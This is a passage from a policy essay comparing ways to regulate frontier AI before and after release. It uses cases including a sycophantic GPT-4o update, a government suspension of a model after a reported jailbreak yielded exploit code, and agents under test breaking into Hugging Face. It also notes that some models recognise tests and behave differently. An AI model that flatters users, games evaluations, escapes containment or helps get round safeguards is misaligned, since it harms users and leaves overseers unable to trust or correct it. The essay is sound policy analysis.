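The tests must also predict what will happen in use. Clinical trials predict common side effects fairly well, because a drug acts on the body the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Some frontier models, however, can recognise a test and behave differently. Examiners can still measure whether a model helps with a particular dangerous task, which is useful when it clearly does, but a finding that it does not is weaker evidence of safety than a successful drug trial. Rare failures are also harder to catch in AI, because a popular model may answer more questions in a day than examiners could check in a year.

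Governments could create an independent examiner, and some people have proposed an AI agency modelled on aviation regulation. It would need enough specialists of its own to understand what developers told it, and independent specialists are scarce. Even with decades of experience, the FAA misunderstood MCAS. Assessors inside AI companies would be in a better position than Boeing's representatives only if someone other than the companies paid them and they had a duty to report safety concerns directly to the regulator.

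AI's main advantage over medicines is that it is easier to monitor after release, at least when a developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can record how people use the model and withdraw it from everyone within hours, whereas drug regulators depend heavily on doctors to report side effects. An examiner could therefore approve such a model provisionally and correct mistakes later. Mistakes with an open-weight model can't be corrected this way, so the examiner would need much stronger evidence of safety before release.

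## What regulation after deployment can and cannot reach in AI

The main argument for regulating AI after release is that whether a general-purpose model does good or harm depends largely on who uses it and for what. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compares such a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Governments regulate those products, and Ng thinks companies would have stopped making useful motors if the law had held them liable for everything people did with the motors. He wants rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or lending, and none for the underlying model.

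In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the company that delivers the email can filter out the fraud, whichever model wrote it. They therefore expect more from better defences and from helping society adapt than from restricting models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* makes a similar case, comparing AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it.

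Defence works better against fraud than against biological weapons, because an email provider can update a filter overnight but a health service cannot develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. Defenders also need time to prepare before attackers have the same tools.

In 2022 the British government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and it left the work to existing regulators. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), officials began to doubt that this was enough after ChatGPT appeared later that year. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models as well, but had not done so when the paper was written. The paper favours a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, alongside rules on use. The officials' doubts seem to have been about what future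 models might do, so they don't show that existing regulators had failed.

A developer can quickly correct or withdraw a model that it hosts, which is another argument for regulating after deployment. But in three recent cases, the time from harm to remedy ranged from a few days to about nine years.

| Case | Start of the harm or risk | Remedy | Interval | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Partial fix on 27 April, old version back by about 29 April | 3 to 5 days | OpenAI, voluntarily |
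| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026, with no harm reported | Suspension on 12 June | 3 days | US Commerce Department |
| AI-generated intimate images | About 2017 | EU ban from 2 December 2026 | About 9 years | EU legislators |

### A flawed update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, a process that took about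 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

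An outside examiner who relied on the same tests would probably have approved the update too. The episode supports Gans's view that people discover some harms only through use, and it shows that a developer can act on the discovery within days. But no regulator made OpenAI act. A company has much less reason to hurry when its users enjoy the fault, as the trial users did here, or when the fault harms somebody else. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a regulator might not have known to look for a problem. Restoring the old version also could not reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

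### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

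The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

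Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the government's case is hard to assess, because its letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told members of Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, S&P Global reported. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, according to Rozenshtein.

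The legal basis was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this basis "novel and uncertain", mainly because users receive a model's answers but not the model itself. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

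Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The model had in effect gone through an approval process after its release, although none had been required beforehand.

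A government can therefore stop a hosted model within hours, even without a law written for the purpose. Whether it should have stopped this one depends on disputed facts. If Anthropic is right, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product for nearly three weeks with no gain in safety. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that they included security staff who used the models to protect computer systems. If Sacks is right, the public was exposed to a serious danger for three days, and the government had no milder option once Anthropic refused its request. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

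### From intimate images to a ban

Apps that use AI to "undress" people in photographs have been spreading since about 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), and people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. The harm was easy to recognise from the start, because the victims are identifiable and anyone can see the images. Yet the EU's AI Act of 2024 did not ban the tools. Outrage over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, later led the EU to ban them. For a short time, Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on request, including the Swedish deputy prime minister.

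In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the Act, and members of the European Parliament pressed for it to include a ban. Negotiators agreed on the package in May 2026 after two failed rounds of talks, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It took effect just over a year after the Commission's proposal, which is fairly quick for EU law, but the other eight years had passed before the proposal.

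The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may not put such a system on the market unless it has adequate safeguards against generating this material, and people may not use one to generate it. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

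Ng could accept a ban on undressing apps, because each is a particular application. The duty to build in safeguards is harder to reconcile with his position, because it also applies to the provider of a general chatbot that some users abuse. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members behind the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that removing images after the harm is done is nowhere near enough. European legislators decided that rules for users and platforms were insufficient, even though this harmful use is unusually easy to define.

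Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day's figures are weak evidence of how the ban will work in the long run, but it will remain difficult to enforce against sites hosted outside the EU.

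The Commission seems to have expected this, because it also questioned the companies through which people find the tools. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Victims can also go directly to court to enforce the ban.

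### What enforcement has produced so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It does not appear to have announced a fine under these powers in their first four months, but that is too short a time to judge them, because investigating a large company can easily take more than a year.

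The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The investigation may end without charges. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes a safety policy and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers. This power could let officials examine conduct inside a laboratory without any law on AI development, but only where the company had made a promise.

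Courts have had less effect. The ruling on the death of a 14-year-old chatbot user only allowed the claim to proceed. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June over the Fable 5 suspension, eleven days after the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so even an unusually fast court could hardly have helped the customers who had lost access. Such a case could still settle whether the government may do the same again.

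### Copies that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the company had not published the model's weights (its trained parameters). With an open-weight model, the same order would not have reached the copies that other people ran.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does while people are using it. Fifteen of them rest on technology that a large commercial provider already operates, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled. Retraining removes the controls built into the model, and none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model for its own purposes. The ratings are one researcher's, though a second person independently rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

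A government can still put pressure on websites that host copies of a model, app stores that distribute products based on it, and payment companies. The EU is trying this with undressing apps, and this pressure may work reasonably well against businesses that need many paying customers. But a criminal group that runs a model on its own computers needs none of these services, and developers can now compress some capable models enough to fit on consumer hardware.

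Suspending a hosted model also encourages customers to choose one that no government can suspend. After the Fable 5 order, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open-weight models, according to an article in Lawfare. If many customers take this advice, each suspension will leave governments in control of a smaller share of the models in use. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order also failed to take the disputed ability away from attackers. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could write the same exploit code, and its Chinese developer has generally published its models' weights.

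A thief who copies the weights of a closed model creates the same problem, except that nobody may know who has the copy. The stolen version may also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that, for their own research, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The police may catch the thief, but they are unlikely to recover every copy. Security rules therefore have to apply before a theft, including before release, when a new model may be especially worth stealing.

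Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. In a process called distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Withdrawing the original model would not affect a model that a rival had already trained this way.

### Harm that nobody can trace

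Authorities can act after a harm only if someone connects it to a model. When users reach the model through the developer's servers, investigators can use the developer's records to make the connection. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days so that it can detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. This helps if investigators discover an attack quickly, but the relevant records may be gone if they discover it six months later. Keeping records for years would help investigators but would expose many innocent users' conversations to theft or surveillance.

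Investigators may be unable to tell from a harm which AI model was used to cause it. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that at least nine models could have produced the exploit code. If a criminal had used that code against a hospital, investigators could not have identified the model from the code alone. They would have needed records from several companies, and they would have found none if the criminal had run an open-weight model on a private computer.

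The harm from the GPT-4o update is difficult to trace for a different reason. OpenAI knows when each version was in use, but someone who left a job or stopped taking medicine that weekend might have done so anyway. Researchers could compare large groups of users before and after the update and might find that the flattering version caused harm overall, but they could not tell which users it had harmed. A court would therefore find it hard to compensate anyone, though a regulator could fine the company or order changes.

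### Use inside the company

A regulator can learn about a public model from users, researchers and journalists. When a company uses a model only internally, the regulator depends almost entirely on what the company reports. Kwon and Casper examined how three laws and one American bill dealt with this as of January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What officials receive | Main weakness |
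|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, except for systems built and used solely for scientific research | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market | The developer decides which changes are large enough to need a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | No independent check, and no definition of "extensively", the word that triggers some duties |
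| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Quarterly risk summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Not in a way that officials can enforce | Code, data and weights if they ask for them | Officials must already know which company to ask |

The three laws in force or already signed improve on a rule that applies only on release, because they all cover internal use in some way. Their common weakness is that they give officials too little information. California's officials, for example, receive a company's summary of its risks but not the test results behind it, so they can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

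Internal models also lack a release date, which for public models provides an obvious time for assessment. Staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to other systems or let it start training runs at any time, and a series of small changes may add up to a much more dangerous system without any one of them requiring a new assessment. Kwon and Casper also point out that companies use their internal models to build the next public ones. Weak oversight inside the company can therefore affect products that officials will examine only later.

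Their study analyzes legal texts, so it cannot show how strictly authorities will apply them. It also appeared before the clearest example of the problem, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing.

Some laws can still apply after the fact in such a case. Tort law does not depend on whether a product has been released, so Hugging Face could in principle claim compensation from a developer that both sides know to be responsible. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences generally require intent and no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI later paused some of its training voluntarily.

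Reporting duties would have helped only if OpenAI had understood earlier what was happening. The deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours start when a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until July. To step in before the break-in, a regulator would have needed to monitor that traffic directly while the tests were still running.

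## How governments can control the development of AI

A regulator who wants to intervene while a company is still training or testing a model needs a law that applies before release. Such laws can range from only requiring a company to tell the government that it is planning a large training run to banning the development of certain systems. Most of the measures in between exist only as proposals or as voluntary practices at some companies.

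| Instrument | What triggers it | What officials see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Planned computation above a set amount | Who is training a model, and roughly how large the run is | Nothing |
| Published risk assessment | The start of training or internal use, or a fixed date | The company's own account of the dangers and its precautions | Nothing, though a false statement can bring a fine |
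| Safety case | The plan for a risky run | An argument that the run is safe, with the evidence for each step | The run, if they reject the argument |
| Embedded evaluators | Being a frontier developer | Daily practice inside the company | Nothing directly, but they can alert someone who has the power |
| Capability threshold | A test result | The result and the safeguards | Further training or use until the safeguards improve |
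| Waiting period | Completion of a much more capable model | Records of how the company uses it | Use of the model to build its successor, for some weeks |
| Licence | The plan to train a model above some limit | Whatever the application must contain | The run |
| Ban | The legal definition of the forbidden system | Mainly chips, power use and reports from staff | Everything the definition covers |

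### Notices and risk assessments

The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to give notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can often give notice before training ends. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold of 10²⁶, under a 2023 order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

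Giving the government notice of a large training run costs a company almost nothing and gives officials time to ask questions. But the size of a run is a poor predictor of what the model will be able to do.

Officials learn more from a risk assessment, although the company writes it. Amodei wants the law to require one whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The assessment would cover security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea, and finds that the reports companies already publish are often alarming and embarrassing to them. But he worries that nobody knows how to specify a report that a reluctant company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to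 satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy. Similarly, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements of California and the EU, and it overlaps only in part with the company's internal framework. There may be an innocent reason for this, since a company can be fined for breaking promises in the legal document and will keep them modest, but officials then learn less from it.

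### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

With a safety case, the company has to persuade an examiner that a training run is safe before it starts. For example, the company might support a claim that AI agents in the run cannot reach the internet with three narrower claims: the network has no route out, a monitor catches any attempt to find one, and engineers can halt the run within minutes. A break-in test would provide evidence for the first claim, planted escape attempts for the second, and a timed drill for the third. The examiner can then concentrate on whichever claim looks weakest.

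A good examiner might have found the weak network restrictions and monitoring behind the OpenAI incidents of 2026, while a poor one would have accepted a well-written safety case. A safety case also fails if its evidence comes from tests that the model recognises as tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases, or at least their own, before anyone first uses the next generation of models. No law in force requires a company to have a safety case accepted before it trains a model.

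Evaluators embedded in AI companies would let officials see more than what a company chooses to write down. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would look at training methods as well as finished models.

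The weak point so far is evaluators' access. Mowshowitz finds that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not shown them everything an employee would see. Diario TI relays a report that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's progress in AI capabilities had almost doubled over the past year, while the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A law could set the terms of access, which voluntary arrangements leave to the company.

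Evaluators also need someone to report threats to. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic threat within 72 hours, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Boeing's in-house representatives had no comparable duty. The bill would still let AI companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

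### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability beyond which a developer must show stronger safeguards before it continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Amodei wants such thresholds in law, set by a qualified agency such as the federal government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but he has not proposed any values.

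Unlike a compute threshold, this kind of rule targets the danger itself. But a company learns that a model has crossed the line only after the model has the ability. Testers may also miss the ability if they don't try very hard to find it or if the model recognises the test.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over a text of *N* tokens is

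−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 40 per cent and the recent model 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they have better ways to monitor what AI systems do.

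The score has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers track it throughout pretraining, so an official could in principle order a halt before the model reached the limit. The model has no obvious way to detect that it is being tested, and the score is hard to fake in either direction without changing how well the model works.

Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are not comparable. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them. A regulator could solve part of this by keeping a secret text and measuring every model on it, per character instead of per token. A harder problem is that perplexity does not capture most of what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4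 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet models improved enormously in that time, mostly because developers taught them to reason at length before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, as Pachocki concedes, so any particular limit is a guess. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he has not explained who would verify that a company had met the conditions for going further. Perplexity would be useful alongside tests of dangerous abilities, but it would leave out far too much to be the only trigger for a law.

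### Waiting periods

Companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If a model did all of this work without people, and its successor did the same, that would be full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent this with a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model. During that time the company could use the model for safety research but not to develop the next frontier model. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

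Amodei compares a waiting period before researchers can use a new model to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. To see why, suppose that developing the new model's successor would take 180 days of research with the old model's help. The new model would speed up this research, but the researchers must keep using the old one until the waiting period ends.

| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
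|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

The 90-day wait delays the next model by a month when AI is a moderately useful assistant, but makes the next model take more than five times as long when AI speeds research up tenfold. The rule therefore slows development much more once humans no longer do much of the work. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted for itself, slows development much less.

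A company could get around the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of which made the model "much more capable" on its own. The exemption for safety research could also allow work that increases capabilities, because methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful too. Someone, probably embedded evaluators, would have to inspect the records of what each model was working on.

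### Licences and bans

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to start a training run above some limit. Licensing is the only instrument short of a ban that can reliably prevent harm during training, but it is also the most demanding for officials, because they must judge a model that does not exist yet from its predecessors and the company's precautions. In the United States, courts might also treat some forms of licensing as a restriction on speech.

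A ban spares regulators from judging each training run, but it depends heavily on how the law defines the banned AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Today's models already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others, so lawmakers would have to decide which abilities count. Even then, a company could not always know beforehand whether a training run would produce those abilities. Enforcement would depend on detecting large groups of chips, and regulators would find it much harder to stop researchers from discovering methods that need fewer chips.

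The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, deals with systems that already exist. It would require developers of the most powerful ones to be able to shut them down. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) describes a graded response to incidents, from slowing a system to stopping it. Lieu argued that the government had embarrassed itself by having to use an export law against Anthropic's models in June. A working switch would help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in if somebody noticed in time to use it.

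### What is law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law on how companies develop frontier models. The binding rules come from the EU and three American states.

| Law | Main threshold | Duties that bind before release | Duties that begin with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development; keep the model secure; report serious incidents | Detailed report on the model |
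| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework; summarise the risks of internal use for state officials; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Public report on each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | Publish a safety framework; summarise the risks of internal use; report incidents | Public report on each new frontier model |

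Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. OpenAI regards all three as parts of a harmonised approach.

None of these laws lets officials stop a training run. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only once the model is on the European market. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to have a safety plan and the means for a full shutdown before they began to train a covered model, and would have made them liable for some critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) attributes later bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

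### The voluntary testing order of June 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency have to devise a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities and deciding which models the order covers (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order expressly rejects any mandatory licence or approval.

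Trump's executive order on AI testing applies to models that are ready for release, so it does not control development, and companies may legally refuse to take part. Mowshowitz argues in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that companies cannot realistically refuse, because the government has many other ways to make life difficult for them. The administration's actions in the following weeks support his argument. It used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

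Dean Ball, who once worked on AI policy in the administration, objects that classified thresholds will leave researchers unsure whether the order covers the model they are training. He also doubts that intelligence agencies can make a model safer in 30 days. Neil Chilson points out that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so they could favour some companies over others. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the White House had shown draft standards to the developers but not to the public.

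The same roundup cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a more formal body, an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American stockbrokers largely police themselves through that authority, under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a government department, but it would depend on the industry it supervised.

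### How the companies' proposals compare

Amodei's proposals changed considerably in six months. In June he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the plan to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The plan is strict, but it consists mostly of approval before release and doesn't restrict internal use.

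On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between progress in ability and progress in safety. Under such a law, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. He still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

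Anthropic's draft bill, which came between the two essays, was far narrower. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only to prevent an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Every other official would lose the power to suspend a model's development or use. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have written the draft for the Congress that existed before the elections. Still, the bill is better evidence of what Anthropic will accept than an outline that sets no values for its capability thresholds.

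OpenAI has moved in the other direction, at least in emphasis. In September, it called for mandatory national rules and for governments to set the conditions under which development should slow or stop. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. But it proposes these as common standards among developers and gives the government no specific role. OpenAI explains that it paused some of its work in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same. That is a good argument for shared rules, and also an argument for making them compulsory, since a rival that refuses to join would gain from everyone else's caution.

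Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction of Amodei's September plan was correct and that its details needed working through, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### Four objections

**Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve.** If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below even the EU's threshold. Critics of SB 53 made this point before it became law. Techopedia's *California’s SB 53* quotes a lawyer who considers computing power an outdated guide to risk and cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example.

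Governments could regulate companies instead of models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that a law on frontier development cover large developers, whatever they train. Such a law would still cover the companies at the frontier as algorithms improve, because they will probably keep spending a lot of money. It would miss a small laboratory that found a much cheaper method. A law could cover both cases if it applied to all developers that spend heavily and to any other developer whose model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's June plan instead applies only when a model exceeds the compute threshold and its developer is large.

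**Regulators lack expertise.** Amodei accepts that officials often know too little to make good decisions, and says this is why he supported only transparency laws until 2026. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that early rules could be badly designed, but also that researchers might need decades to understand the risks well. He recommended starting with rough practices and revising them often.

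Amodei proposes making up for a shortage of government experts by licensing private evaluators, although somebody in government must still be able to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. CAISSI might do this, but the government has renamed it twice, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how changes in CAISSI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. A shortage of experts is most serious for safety cases and licences, which require officials to evaluate difficult technical arguments. It matters less for notices and waiting periods, where officials mainly need accurate records, so a government short of experts could begin with those.

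**Incumbents may write the rules.** Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who fears that large laboratories with many lawyers will write rules that keep new rivals out. He also complains that Amodei gives no attention to how the officials with the power to stop AI would be controlled.

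Supporters usually reply that the rules would exempt small companies. A challenger that spends $1 billion a year on research could afford an audit, so Anthropic's thresholds would do little to shut out start-ups. The waiting period would even help followers, because it applies to companies that advance the frontier. Capture could instead produce rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks that Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight, despite what its head writes in essays, and there is some evidence for his view in the October draft. The June suspension shows that officials already have a good deal of power, with few procedures to limit it, and a clear law could reduce that danger.

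**A national law has only limited power over foreign developers.** A country can set conditions for access to its market. OpenAI, an American company, has written a framework to comply with European rules. But such conditions cannot cover a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country, or stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He thinks this would preserve the American lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at best, and so leave time for caution. One 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days. By the calculation above, the delay would be shorter unless AI was already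 doing most of the research.

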